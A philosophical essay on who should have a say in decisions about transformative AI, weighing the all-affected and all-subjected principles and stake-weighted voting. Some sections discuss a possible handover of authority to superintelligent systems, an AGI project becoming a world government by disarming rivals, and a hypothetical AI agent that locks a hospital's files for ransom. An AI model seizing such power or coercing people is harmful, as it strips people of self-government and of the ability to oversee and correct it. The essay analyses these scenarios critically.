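An AI company might compare itself to the woman with the suitors. It owns the computers and pays the engineers, so outsiders who dislike its plans would have no more right to a vote than the suitors do. The comparison fails for people the company puts in danger, because they could lose their lives, while a rejected suitor loses nothing he already had. The comparison works better for people who would only miss the benefits. The woman with the incurable disease has a large stake in whether the company continues, which gives her a claim to be heard but probably doesn't entitle her to make the engineers work. So people with equally large stakes may be due different kinds of say.

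Carens also argues that some options are wrong no matter who takes part in choosing them. His example is migrant workers who would sign away basic rights to be admitted to a rich country, and he observes that desperate people will agree to almost anything. By the same reasoning, if it is wrong to risk the lives of people who refuse the risk, a worldwide majority vote could not make it right.

Meddlesome preferences cause a different difficulty. Arrhenius imagines being so disgusted by another person's reading or sex life that his own well-being suffers. He is worse off, but he should have no power over what the other person does in private. He answers that the right measure of interests for democracy will leave out such effects, even though a measure of well-being might include them. Lagerspetz warns that the measure for democracy will be hard to construct, because it has to exclude both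 trivial harms and a fundamentalist's distress about his neighbors, without letting some authority decide for people what is good for them.

A man who hates the thought of strangers confiding in AI companions has no claim to a say in how those companions talk, but a mother whose son has withdrawn from his friends to talk to one does. Many people would fall in between, such as someone who fears that a general decline in human friendship will leave her with fewer friends. These disputes matter for the rules of particular products, but they hardly affect who belongs to the demos for superintelligence, because even someone who objects to it on meddlesome grounds has to live with the consequences.

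### Is a worldwide demos workable?

Whelan and Dahl complained that the principle would require a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius replies that this counts against the principle as a decision method but not as an ideal. Warren adds that overlapping bodies for single issues already exist among United Nations agencies and treaty organizations, though most are not very democratic. He also thinks that having everyone vote on everything is alarming only if any effect entitles a person to an equal vote. People can influence decisions by arguing in public, organizing, protesting, suing, supporting advocacy groups or leaving, and they tend to use these powers most on the issues that matter most to them.

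Including everyone affected usually requires a new electorate for each decision. The largest decisions about transformative AI can all share one electorate, but it is enormous. Warren acknowledges the objection that as an electorate grows, each member's say shrinks to almost nothing in practice. The principle is meant both to give people control and to protect them, and this objection counts more heavily against the first reason. A person with one vote among billions can hardly feel that she decided the result. But her vote may still protect her, because she shares her most important interests, such as staying alive, with everyone else who votes. The case for a world electorate on AI may therefore depend more on protecting people than on giving each of them control.

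Warren's other ways of having a say also work less well for transformative AI than in most of his examples. People can't escape the effects by leaving if the effects are everywhere. Lawsuits and protests usually start after people have seen some harm, which is too late if the harm is extinction. They also depend, as Warren stresses, on rights that states provide, and billions of people live in states that do not reliably provide them.

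### Consideration without a vote

Lagerspetz accepts a weaker principle, that affected people have a right to be heard. They might be entitled to be informed or consulted, to appeal, or to sue. Universities, hospitals and firms often grant such rights without giving everyone they affect an equal vote. He thinks that equal votes belong only in the state, where officials act in the name of all the citizens. He says that, as a Finn, he may be more affected by some decisions of the American government than by those of his own. The American government may then have a duty to take his interests into account, but he has no right to take part in American politics.

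A hearing is a serious alternative, and it would improve on what AI companies now offer people in other countries. Whether it is enough depends on the purpose of giving people a say. A hearing can protect people's interests if the decision-maker is impartial, or if ignoring them has consequences. A hospital that disregards its patients may lose in court, but an AI company that disregards people in Jakarta risks much less, and it isn't impartial, because it has money and its place in a race at stake. If the purpose is also to let people share in making the decision, a hearing cannot be enough, because someone else still decides.

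Lagerspetz's view that equal votes belong to states is also compatible with some global democracy. He allows that some global problems may need strong global institutions, perhaps with coercive powers, and that those institutions may need democratic elements to prevent abuse. If controlling superintelligence is such a problem, people everywhere would get a say because a powerful institution governed them, not merely because AI affects them.

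### Votes in proportion to stakes

Besides deciding who gets a say, we can decide how much say each person gets. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey propose that people's power in any decision should be proportional to their stakes. A person's stake is how much better or worse off they would be under one option than under another. They treat equal votes as a special case that suits general elections, where citizens' stakes are roughly equal. They note that every election so far has used unequal weights, because outsiders' votes have a weight of zero.

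Angell and Huseby argue that equal votes can be disrespectful when stakes are very unequal, because people who hardly care can overrule people whose lives depend on the result. In their example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different voter, who favors it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, and everyone loses on the issue they care about most. If votes are weighted by how much each proposal affects each voter, all three pass.

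Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove that if everyone votes for whatever is in their interest, and each person's voting weight equals their stake, the option with the greater total benefit always wins. The winning option has more total weight behind it than against it, and since the weights are the stakes, the people who gain from it must gain more in total than the others lose. Weighted voting also avoids the cycles that can occur under majority rule, in which voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because total benefits can always be ranked. The weights have to be worked out separately for each pair of options, because a person may have a great deal at stake between building superintelligence now and never building it, but almost nothing between building it in June and in September.

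An example shows both the appeal and the weakness of weighting votes by stakes. Suppose a hundred people are deciding whether to build an AI system. Ten of them would gain 50 units of well-being each, and the other ninety would lose 5 each, perhaps because their wages would fall. With equal votes, they reject the system by 90 to 10. If each vote is weighted by how much the voter stands to gain or lose, they accept it by 500 to 450.

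Now suppose that the system also has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each person would lose 2,000 units. Each person's expected loss from the catastrophe is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, or 20 units. Each of the ten now expects to gain 30 units, and each of the ninety expects to lose 25. The weighted vote is now 2,250 to 300 against the system. The next table shows the results at other probabilities.

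| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss per person | Weight for building | Weight against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 | 450 | Build |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 498 | 468 | Build |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.5 | 495 | 495 | Tie |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 300 | 2,250 | Do not build |
| 1 in 10 | 200 | 0 | 19,950 | Do not build |

With weighted votes, the outcome depends on whether the risk from superintelligence is above or below 1 in 4,000, and nobody can estimate that risk with anything like that precision. Someone must still choose a probability to calculate the weights, and that choice may settle the result. A company that argued for a low estimate would also be arguing for more votes for its own side. Equal votes go against building in every row, and voters don't have to agree on a probability before casting them.

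Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider the complaint that if anyone could measure stakes this well, there would be no need to vote. They answer that a stake shows how much a choice matters to a person but not which option she prefers. That is a good answer for a case like a new road, where planners can tell who lives nearby without knowing who wants it. In the AI example, though, the risk determines both the size of the ten's stakes and which option they should prefer. They should vote for building if the risk is 1 in 100 and against it if the risk is 1 in 10. At 1 in 40 their expected gain and loss cancel, so their votes would have no weight, even though the decision could enrich them or kill them.

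One could repair this by adding the sizes of a person's possible gains and losses, so that they don't cancel. At a risk of 1 in 10, each of the ten would then have a stake of 250 and each of the ninety a stake of 205. The larger the catastrophe's share of these stakes, the more equal the weights become.

Lagerspetz had already made the general objection that weighted voting requires people to agree on what the issues are, whose interests they affect, by how much, and how to balance those interests fairly. These are the things people in politics mostly disagree about.

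Defenders of proportional say disagree about what fairness requires. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want a person's stake to reflect social justice, so that benefits to worse-off people can count for more. If the ninety are poor and each unit they lose counts for 12 percent more, their weight in the version without catastrophe rises from 450 to 504, and the vote goes against building. Angell and Huseby object that this writes one contested theory of justice into the voting rules before anyone has voted on it. They would measure only how much a decision affects each person's interests, and give her a share of the votes equal to her share of the total effect.

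Their version makes it more urgent to ask whether the rich would dominate. Lagerspetz notes that people once had between 1 and 100 votes in Swedish and Finnish local elections, depending on the taxes they paid, and that Prussia divided its voters into three classes by tax. Defenders justified such systems partly by claiming that people with more property had more at stake. The ten winners in the example could easily be shareholders in an AI company. Angell and Huseby reply that they care about autonomy, which is not the same as money. A billionaire with a bad investment may have less at stake than a few poor people who would lose a place central to their way of life. On that measure, an investor who loses a tenth of her fortune might well count for less than a clerk who loses the only work she knows, though the clerk would need to trust whoever measured their stakes.

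Goodin and Ana Tanasoca suggested a scheme that requires much less measuring. Everyone would have the same total voting power and could divide it among the decisions that affect them, revealing their stakes by how they divided it. Angell and Huseby object that the scheme equalizes power for its own sake. They imagine that Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden, both fall in love with Australians and so acquire an interest in Australia's border rules. Albert's vote in Australia would have to count for less than Brita's because France is the more powerful state, even though the Australian rules matter equally to both their lives. The scheme has another drawback for AI, because a person who used all their voting power on one irreversible decision would have none left for others, though many people might think that worthwhile.

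### Age, health and the size of a stake

Bostrom's work gives some idea of how much the stakes could differ among people now alive. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching superintelligence immediately would then raise life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 percent. That limit depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, without improving its quality, the limit would be 33 percent under the same formula.

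These are averages. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should, other things equal, prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose and many of them cannot wait for a safer one. To see what this means for voting, take one person with 5 years left to live and another with 60. Suppose the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, and that launching would either give each of them 20 extra years or kill everyone immediately. The table gives the expected change in years of life from launching.

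| Risk that everyone dies | Person with 5 years left | Person with 60 years left |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +17.5 | +12 |
| 30% | +12.5 | −4 |
| 50% | +7.5 | −20 |

At a risk of 10 percent, the older and the younger person should both want to launch. At 30 percent they disagree, and the older person has about three times as much at stake. At 50 percent they still disagree, but the younger person has more at stake. To weight their votes by stake, officials would have to know each person's health as well as the risk, and a change in the estimated risk would shift power from one generation to the other.

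People may also not vote in line with these figures. Bostrom notes that an old woman may prefer a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, that groups may disagree about how dangerous the technology is, and that some people misjudge their own interests. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58, finds it abhorrent to argue for speeding up AI in present circumstances, and fears that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom says his analysis does not on its own imply any particular policy.

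Warren agrees that people with more at stake have a stronger claim to be included, but he doubts that the public would accept weighted votes as legitimate. Citizens of democracies regard the equal vote as a public sign that everyone has equal worth, and they would see weighted votes as creating classes of citizens. He would keep votes equal and let other kinds of influence vary, as when schools consult parents more closely than other taxpayers. In a worldwide decision about superintelligence, everyone could have one vote, while patients waiting for treatments and workers in the most exposed jobs could have stronger rights to see the evidence and put their case. Brighouse and Fleurbaey could accept equal votes here without giving up their own view, at least as an approximation, because every voter's life would be at stake, and nobody could measure the remaining differences in stakes without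 first settling how dangerous the technology is.

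## The case for including everyone subjected

A decision can endanger people without requiring anything of them. The Danes across the water from the Barsebäck plant had good reason to worry about it, but Swedish law required nothing of them. Supporters of the all-subjected principle would give a vote only to the people a decision binds or coerces. They think people it merely affects may deserve protection or compensation, but not a vote.

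The idea goes back to Rousseau and Kant, who thought that free people give themselves the laws they obey. People who must follow rules that only others may write are not governing themselves, however good the rules are. Many supporters also like the principle because it seems to produce roughly the electorates that democracies already have. American laws mostly bind people in America, so the principle would give those people the vote. If that were right, the principle would avoid the worldwide electorate that the all-affected principle leads to.

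### From self-government to a vote

The philosopher Vuko Andrić tries to derive the principle from the meaning of the word "democracy", in a paper collected in Bowman's *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022). He starts with the platitude that in a democracy the people govern themselves. Anyone who favors democracy should therefore accept that a group ought to be entitled to govern itself. A group governs itself only if the people who make a decision are exactly the people governed by it. Democratic decision-making also gives everyone in the deciding group an equal right to take part. He concludes that a person should have a say in a decision if, and only if, she is governed by it.

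The same steps would support the all-affected principle if governing people meant affecting their interests. Andrić thinks this is a much less natural use of "govern". A country that subsidizes its timber industry is not governing the foreigners who would have profited if it had subsidized metal instead. People can still argue for giving those foreigners a vote, but in his view they are arguing for something other than democracy.

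War and pollution look like counterexamples, because many people feel that a neighboring country's citizens should have a say when a country decides to attack them or to build heavy industry where the wind will carry smoke into their cities. Andrić argues that the wrongness of such a war doesn't depend on who could vote. If the neighbor's citizens had voted too, but the attacking country had more people and the joint electorate chose war, the war would still seem wrong.

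This shows only that the war is objectionable for more than one reason. If a surgeon botches an operation on an unwilling patient, the patient's consent would not have excused the botching, but the lack of consent is still an objection to the operation.

Andrić concedes that one vote among millions gives nobody control over the result, so he treats self-government as something a group has. Andreas Bengtson and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen object that a group would still govern itself if it left out one person, so collective self-government can't explain why that person deserves a vote. Andrić compares leaving one person out to getting one exam question wrong. The student has done well, but she hasn't answered everything correctly. By this measure, an American electorate that made rules for the whole world would score about 4 percent.

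### What counts as being subject

Andrić leaves open whether being subject to a decision means being coerced, having a duty to obey, or something else. The choice affects his own example. He says that a country does not govern its neighbor's citizens by going to war with them, but bombing a city until it surrenders is clearly coercion, so under the first definition the city's residents would be subject to the decision to bomb them.

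In 2008 the political philosopher Arash Abizadeh argued that states have no right to control their borders unilaterally, because border controls coerce foreigners. Border guards stop, detain and deport foreigners, and the threat of this deters many others. If a state owes a say to everyone it coerces, it owes foreigners a say in its border rules. It can't justify excluding them by saying they are outside the demos, because the border is what puts them there. Abizadeh concluded that the demos is in principle unbounded. Miller replied that coercion forces a person to do a particular thing, whereas keeping someone out of one country leaves her other options.

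Their disagreement bears on Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies, which would deny advanced chips to adversary countries. By Abizadeh's reasoning, people in those countries could probably demand a say in the export rules. Miller could answer that the rules only close off one source of chips, though this would be less convincing if coalition members made nearly all advanced chips.

A law can also claim authority over people it will never coerce. In another paper in the same volume, Goodin and Arrhenius imagine that Sweden makes it a crime to run an online betting site anywhere in the world. Swedish police would hardly ever catch an Australian offender, but the law would still purport to bind Australians. The USA PATRIOT Act similarly forbids anyone anywhere to give material support to terrorists. If Sweden has no authority over Australians and its law creates no real duty for them, Goodin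 and Arrhenius think it would be doubly presumptuous to claim that authority without offering them a vote.

The political scientist Ludvig Beckman denies that coercion explains what it is to be subject to law. A highway robber coerces his victims but gives them no rules of conduct. Members of a parliament have a legal duty to follow its procedures, even though nobody usually prosecutes them for failing to. On Beckman's account, rules of conduct are law when they belong to a system with further rules for making and changing them, and a body that decides what they require in disputed cases. States have such systems, but so do housing associations, sports clubs, companies and some pirate crews.

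Table manners are not law in this sense. People follow them and may suffer for breaking them, but nobody enacted them, so there was no decision for anyone to take part in. If dinner guests agreed on a procedure for setting table rules and on someone to settle disputes, every guest would have a claim to take part in setting the rules.

These accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same event. If an AI agent locked a hospital's files and demanded payment, it would be coercing the staff, which on a strict coercion reading would give them a claim to a say. For Beckman, the staff would be victims of a robbery, and the remedy would be to stop the robbery rather than give them a vote.

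### Why the principle does not stay narrow

Goodin and Arrhenius argue that every way of defining subjection gives votes to the wrong people, at least for anyone who hoped to keep roughly today's electorates. One of their examples is the American conscription law of 1917, which required men aged 21 to 30 to register. One could say that only those men were subject to it, or that everyone in the world was, since everyone had a conditional duty to register if they were male, of that age and living in the United States.

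The same choice arises for laws about AI. Suppose the United States required a license for training any model above a certain size.

| Reading of the law | Who is subject to it | Who votes |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | People in the US who train such models | A few developers |
| Wide | Everyone in the world, on condition that they train such a model in the US | Everyone in the world |
| Mixed | Everyone in the US, on condition that they train such a model | Everyone in the US |

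On the narrow reading, only the companies would vote on their own regulation. Goodin and Arrhenius make the same objection about pollution laws, which the polluters would decide without the people who drink the water. The wide reading includes the people in danger, but for the wrong reason. A clerk in Manila would get a vote because she might one day train a huge model in California, not because someone else's model might take her job or kill her.

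The mixed reading comes closest to present practice. But it assumes that only people inside the country count, which the principle was supposed to establish. It would also include foreign residents, and everyone abroad whenever a law claims to apply worldwide. People who may move to the country later are a harder case.

Miller suggested giving a vote to those who are subject to a significant proportion of a state's laws, which would exclude tourists. Goodin and Arrhenius answer that counting laws is pointless, since a legislature can put the same duties into one statute or ten. A few laws may also matter more to a person than all the others together. But asking which laws matter most to people means asking how the laws affect them. Goodin and Arrhenius suspect that being subject to a law is just one way of being affected by it.

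Their case is strong against anyone who chose the principle because it seemed modest, but weaker against Abizadeh, who accepts an unbounded demos. He would still have to answer the objection about polluters, because a demos of everyone a law coerces leaves out some people the law fails to protect.

### Building, releasing and setting rules

A company that trains a model may create a system that changes everyone's life, but it doesn't tell strangers what to do. The laws that protect its work do bind people, since police would remove protesters who blocked the entrance to a data center. Americans are therefore subject to the rules under which American companies build, while people in other countries mostly are not. So on the usual readings, the all-subjected principle gives the decision to build to a national electorate at most.

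The principle also treats a ban and a license differently. If Congress forbade anyone in the world to build superintelligence, the law would claim authority over everyone, so everyone should have a vote on it. If Congress let American companies go ahead, it would be commanding no foreigners, so foreigners should have no vote on whether to take the risk.

Andrić could reply that building transformative AI may still be wrong even if the right people made the decision, because it violates people's rights or has terrible expected consequences. That works for an unprovoked war, which most of us can condemn without a vote. But people disagree much more about how much danger is worth accepting for cures and wealth, and somebody has to settle the matter. If the builders are the ones who judge whether building is wrong, it is little comfort to the people in danger that the builders could be mistaken.

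Releasing an AI system usually doesn't impose rules on anyone either. People may have to use a new system to keep their jobs, but that is market pressure, not an enacted rule. The principle applies when an organization uses the system to govern. If a tax office lets a model decide what people owe, those people are subject to the model's decisions, though in a democracy most of them can already vote for the government that uses it.

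The rules for using an AI system fit Beckman's account of law well. An AI company's usage policy tells people what they may not do, the company has procedures for changing it, and its staff decide whether a user has broken it. Users in every country would then have a presumptive claim to help write the policy, and people under the authority of other kinds of firms would have a similar claim over those firms' rules. Beckman allows that other reasons can outweigh such a claim, and one might be that a user can switch to another chatbot more easily than a resident can leave a state.

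The principles that an AI system follows are mostly instructions to the system. A chatbot that refuses to help with a weapon denies the user some assistance but doesn't order the user to do anything. That would change if the system gained power over people, because its principles would then serve as their constitution.

### The dispute over a handover

People governed by an AI system would be subjected to it on any of these accounts. It could coerce them, it would claim authority to command them, and they would live under its system of rules. If its authority covered the whole world, everyone alive would be subject to it, and so would people born later, whose claims raise separate problems.

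Leaders of AI companies argued about such a handover in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus, according to people familiar with internal discussions. They think that humanity will hand over authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should do so safely instead of fighting to keep control. Mills also cited a February interview in which Amodei said that people would want to leave decisions to AI where lives and safety depend on them. She noted that he had also described many cases in which people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often advocated human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

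Mills contrasted these views with public statements by two rivals, neither of whom had named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future".

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he believed in surrendering human free will to AI. Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* reports that he called government by AI a "terrible idea" and said that the case against autocracy applies equally to it. He distinguished government by AI from letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, about which he has mixed views. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. *Anthropic CEO warns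 against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Axios stood by its story and that Altman had also called a gradual handover a terrible idea. It adds that the executives may disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Axios's story and Amodei's denial could both be accurate, since some employees may believe something their chief executive does not.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is close to the one behind the all-subjected principle. A self-driving car completes a task without giving anyone orders, but some tasks consist largely of giving orders. An AI system that ran air traffic control would tell pilots what to do, and many of its decisions would be life-critical. The principle would apply if people had to obey the system, whatever its owners called the job.

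The principle allows a handover only if everyone the system would rule has a say in the decision. In their quoted remarks, the executives do not say who should decide. At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. "People" could mean everyone or only a handful. If one company's board ruled the world through a superintelligence that obeyed it, humans would be in control, but nearly everyone would live under rules they had no part in making.

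Even a worldwide vote might not be enough for a permanent handover. The voters would make one decision and from then on obey rules that an AI system wrote. If the point of the principle is that people should make their own laws, the voters would be using self-government to give it up, much as a person might sign herself into slavery.

A handover may also happen without anyone deciding on it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes Ball's view that people in the industry expect AI to take over more and more of society because they think this is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People might then follow AI advice in nearly everything without ever having been obliged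 to. Following it would be more like observing table manners than obeying a law, and on Beckman's account there would be no decision in which they should have had a say.

### When the builder becomes the government

In the argument so far, building AI commands nobody, and only a later handover subjects people to anything. But the two may not stay separate. *AGI and World Government* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, might become a world government in practice without anyone planning it.

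The argument assumes that the builders can make AI follow their intentions. They would have to choose the constitution the system obeys, and the project's governing board would probably decide what to do where the text was unclear or needed changing. If AGI then quickly improved itself to superintelligence, the project could gain an enormous lead. It might automate more than 99 percent of the economy, build an army very fast, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. For a time, whoever controlled the project would determine what happened in the world and could choose whether to give the power back.

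Forethought describes the note as work in progress. Its argument depends on how fast and how far AI improves, how much the project needs outsiders, and who runs it. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force. Other countries could restrain a national project by threatening war or by withholding parts for making chips. A group of governments would be harder to restrain, since it might control the entire chip supply chain.

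Forethought nonetheless thinks this scenario strengthens the case for a project run by several democracies, because each could resist if another became authoritarian. It does not recommend giving every country a vote, because the United States would be unlikely to agree and a larger share of voters might favor authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the military, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join such a project. Forethought adds that moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude, while expanding from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more.

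This way of counting is reasonable if the aim is to represent a wide range of moral views. Under the all-subjected principle, however, the relevant number is how many people must obey without a vote, and that would still be about 6 billion if every democracy joined the project and it became a world government. Forethought proposes that the project offer countries outside it large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. If the project kept those promises, it would not be governing these countries, and the principle would give them no grounds for objection. But they would have to trust the project to keep its word.

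### Before subjection begins, or after

Goodin and Arrhenius apply the principle to everyone who would be subject to a law if it passed. Nobody is subject to a law until it passes, they point out, so a vote limited to those already subject would always come too late. Likewise, everyone an AI system would rule should have a say before it receives authority.

It is less clear whether the people a superintelligent system would rule should also have a say before anyone builds it, because at that point there may be no proposal for it to govern. In one of Goodin and Arrhenius's examples, an Australian becomes subject to most Swedish laws only if she moves to Sweden, so she can avoid them by staying at home. In another, a 17-year-old American boy will have to register for possible military service when he turns 18, without doing anything to bring this about, which seems to give him a stronger claim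 to a vote on the registration law now. People whom a superintelligent project came to rule would be in his position, since they would become subject to it without having moved anywhere or signed anything.

But the boy's birthday is nearly certain, while a world government that grows out of an AI project is only a possibility. If any chance of future subjection were enough, everyone could demand a vote on the founding of any political party or army that might one day seize power. Goodin and Arrhenius ask how soon and how certain subjection must be, and the principle doesn't specify either. Plausibly, a claim to a say in advance grows with the chance of subjection and with the difficulty of undoing it. The all-subjected principle would then come close to the all-affected principle for the most powerful systems, but would not apply to most ordinary AI development.

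Few states began with a vote of all their subjects, and many became democracies later, so one could argue that people governed by an AI project could also win a say later. But those who held power were often slow to share it. Goodin recalls that many middle-class people in Britain lost interest in reform once the Reform Act of 1832 had given them the vote. Workers could keep pressing for reform partly because employers needed their labor and governments needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. A project that had automated nearly all work and built its own army would not depend on people in these ways, so those without a vote could not win one by striking or refusing to fight.

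The same problem affects Forethought's suggestion that a project should begin under temporary rules, with a binding agreement to renegotiate them after some years. Forethought cites Intelsat, the international satellite organization, which began this way. Intelsat's members could hold each other to their agreement because none of them had gained overwhelming power in the meantime. A project that developed superintelligence could break its agreement if no outsider was strong enough to enforce it.

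Giving people a say only after the system exists can therefore be enough if some outside power is still able to shut the project down. People could then vote on the system's authority when they knew more about it. For a company, the outside power would most likely be its own government. But unless foreigners also had a say in what that government did, the clerk in Manila would depend on a foreign state instead of a foreign company.

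## The case against any general principle

Both principles give strange results when applied to every decision. The all-affected principle seems to give rejected suitors a say in a marriage, and the all-subjected principle may let polluters decide pollution law. Supporters usually respond by refining their principle, but the political philosopher Laura Valentini thinks they should stop looking for a general one. In *Who Should Decide?* (2024), she argues that no single rule determines who should take part in every decision, and that the right decision-makers will not always be a democratic electorate.

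### Who, how and what

Valentini separates three questions about any decision: who should make it, how they should make it, and what they should choose. Suppose Marc wants to give money to charity. He should be the one to choose the charity, because the money is his. He should choose by comparing how much good different charities do, and he should avoid the corrupt and wasteful ones. Answering one question doesn't settle the others, so Marc may be the right person to decide and still choose a useless charity.

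The reasons for putting someone in charge also differ from case to case. Marc decides because forcing him would violate his autonomy, and because a forced gift is hardly a gift. A lecturer sets her own course's exam mainly because this tends to produce fairer and better exams. In university hiring, the whole department could vote, or a few members could decide, perhaps with outside experts. A full vote gives more people a sense of ownership but can end in stalemate if the department is badly divided. Valentini thinks the best procedure depends on the department.

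She then treats democracy the same way. She uses "democracy" to mean a family of institutions with universal suffrage, free and fair elections, and broadly majority voting. Calling these institutions democratic doesn't explain why citizens should hold power through them. A useful answer would mention stability, basic rights or the equal status of citizens. But elections don't secure these things everywhere, and in a bitterly divided country they may foreseeably lead to chaos. Democracy is therefore one answer to the question of who decides, and a good one only in the right conditions. In each case, the right decision-makers depend on the values at stake and what is feasible.

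On this view, the all-affected principle mostly applies to how people should make decisions rather than who should make them. Decision-makers should usually consider the interests of the people they affect, but there are exceptions. For example, a hiring committee should not favor a candidate because he needs the money.

The all-subjected principle fails for other reasons. The police may remove an intruder from Valentini's apartment although he had no part in her decision to keep him out, and a teacher may give her pupils instructions without letting them vote. Having a vote also doesn't always create a duty to obey. Valentini imagines a neighborhood that votes for an expensive scheme to beautify its streets. One resident has no interest in prettier streets and didn't use his vote. She thinks he has no obligation to pay.

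*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) takes a similar view of automated systems that help decide who gets a job, welfare or release before trial. It argues that the right way to make such power legitimate depends on the kind of power and the drawbacks of each method.

Arrhenius could accept much of this, since he too lets the method vary. Valentini would use the word "equality" for his ideal of a fair distribution of power, and she sees only a rhetorical advantage in calling it democratic. Their disagreement is partly about wording, because Arrhenius also lets other ideals override a person's claim to a say. But he thinks those ideals limit a claim that members of the demos already have, while Valentini thinks they help determine who should decide in the first place.

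### Brexit and the American election

Valentini tests her view on two votes in 2016. She is Italian and had lived in Britain for several years, but she could not vote in the referendum on leaving the European Union. Like other foreigners, she also had no vote in the US presidential election. Both exclusions troubled her, but the first troubled her considerably more.

If the all-affected principle were correct, she should have felt the reverse. She could escape Brexit, and later did by moving to Germany, while nobody could escape the effects of an American president's decisions about climate and war. The all-subjected principle doesn't explain her reaction either. Both countries forbid her to steal on their territory and threaten to punish her if she does. She was more likely to be in Britain, but she argues that this made British law affect her more without making her more subject to it.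 She also felt closer to Britain than to the United States, yet she did not resent having no vote in British general elections.

She offers two explanations. The first is that Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, while a worldwide vote for the American president would be impracticable. The second is that she had moved to Britain on the understanding that EU citizenship protected her rights there, so the referendum let one party to an implicit deal change its terms. She admits that the second is disputable, since every member country had always been free to leave the Union.

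The first explanation matters more for AI. Valentini reasons that if people are obliged to do only what they can, the United States did not wrong her by leaving her out. The same reasoning might excuse a government that lets a company build superintelligence without asking the rest of the world, since no worldwide electorate exists.

But what is feasible depends partly on the people who now hold power. A government that argues against global governance, as the American delegation did in India, has a weak excuse if it says that consulting a global electorate is infeasible. Even when consultation really is infeasible, that does not authorize a government to decide without it.

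### Does AI need a new electorate?

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), Himmelreich opposes the call for more people to take part directly in more decisions about AI. He raises five objections: AI does not need democratic legitimation of its own; existing institutions already do much of what the reformers want; wide participation takes resources, which leads to injustice; it is morally shortsighted in ways that create new problems; and it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted the call. He would rather make the executive and administrative parts of government more democratic.

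His first objection depends on when something needs democratic legitimation. According to *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024), he gives several sufficient conditions, including coercion and a pervasive impact on people's lives. He argues that AI never has such an impact by itself, because it always belongs to an institution that already has the relevant power. If a tax office uses a model to look for fraud, for example, the tax office, not the model, needs legitimation, and voters already have some control over the office.

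Wielinga and Buijsman answer that social networks and search engines get their influence from their algorithms. Transformative AI is an even harder case for Himmelreich, because it could give a company powers that no institution has ever had.

Wielinga and Buijsman also deny that existing laws make further participation redundant. Voters who supported a law requiring watermarks on everything that generative AI produces have not thereby decided that employers may replace translators with AI. Wielinga and Buijsman worry about domination, which the political theorist Iris Marion Young saw wherever some people determine the conditions of other people's actions without reciprocation. They think having a say is valuable even when it changes nothing. In one experiment they cite, an algorithm divided goods among a group's members. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it fairer,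 but letting them discuss and change the result did, although 80 percent of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that participants may simply have realized that the original division was already the best one.

The objection about resources seems stronger. Himmelreich points out that the most marginalized people lack the time, money and connections to take part. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and asking them to help govern AI rather than design it. The objection is also weaker against a vote on one or two large questions than against long consultations on every product.

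Consultations can also fail to change who holds power. The Odyssean Institute, which draws on Himmelreich, notes that OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to test ways of gathering public views, but their work was purely advisory. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) grants that democratizing AI may have drawbacks but cautions against dismissing it prematurely.

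Himmelreich also argues that because companies can easily sell AI across borders, "the society that lives under AI is the global society". This is a problem for anyone who wants to include everyone, but also for his own proposal, because more democratic agencies in Washington would still answer to Americans. A new way to take part might be redundant for an American who can already vote for Congress, but the clerk in Manila has no institution through which she can influence an American company. His objections are therefore most convincing within a single democracy.

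### Votes for employees

William Chan applies the boundary problem to companies in *The boundary problem of democratising AI in the workplace* (2026). He concludes that companies may refuse to give outsiders an equal say in designing AI products and in the internal bodies that oversee them.

Chan considers four grounds for including someone: the decision affects them, they share solidarity with the other members, they have to obey the decision, or including them would have good effects. He thinks outsiders usually meet only the first, while employees have a stronger claim because they share a culture and take orders from managers. He doubts that companies need to treat outsiders as equals to benefit from their knowledge, since companies can already invite people to test products and let experts sort through the responses. An essay from Publix points out that good decisions about AI require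 more than technical expertise, because they also depend on values. Chan could reply that companies can hear about people's values without giving them equal power.

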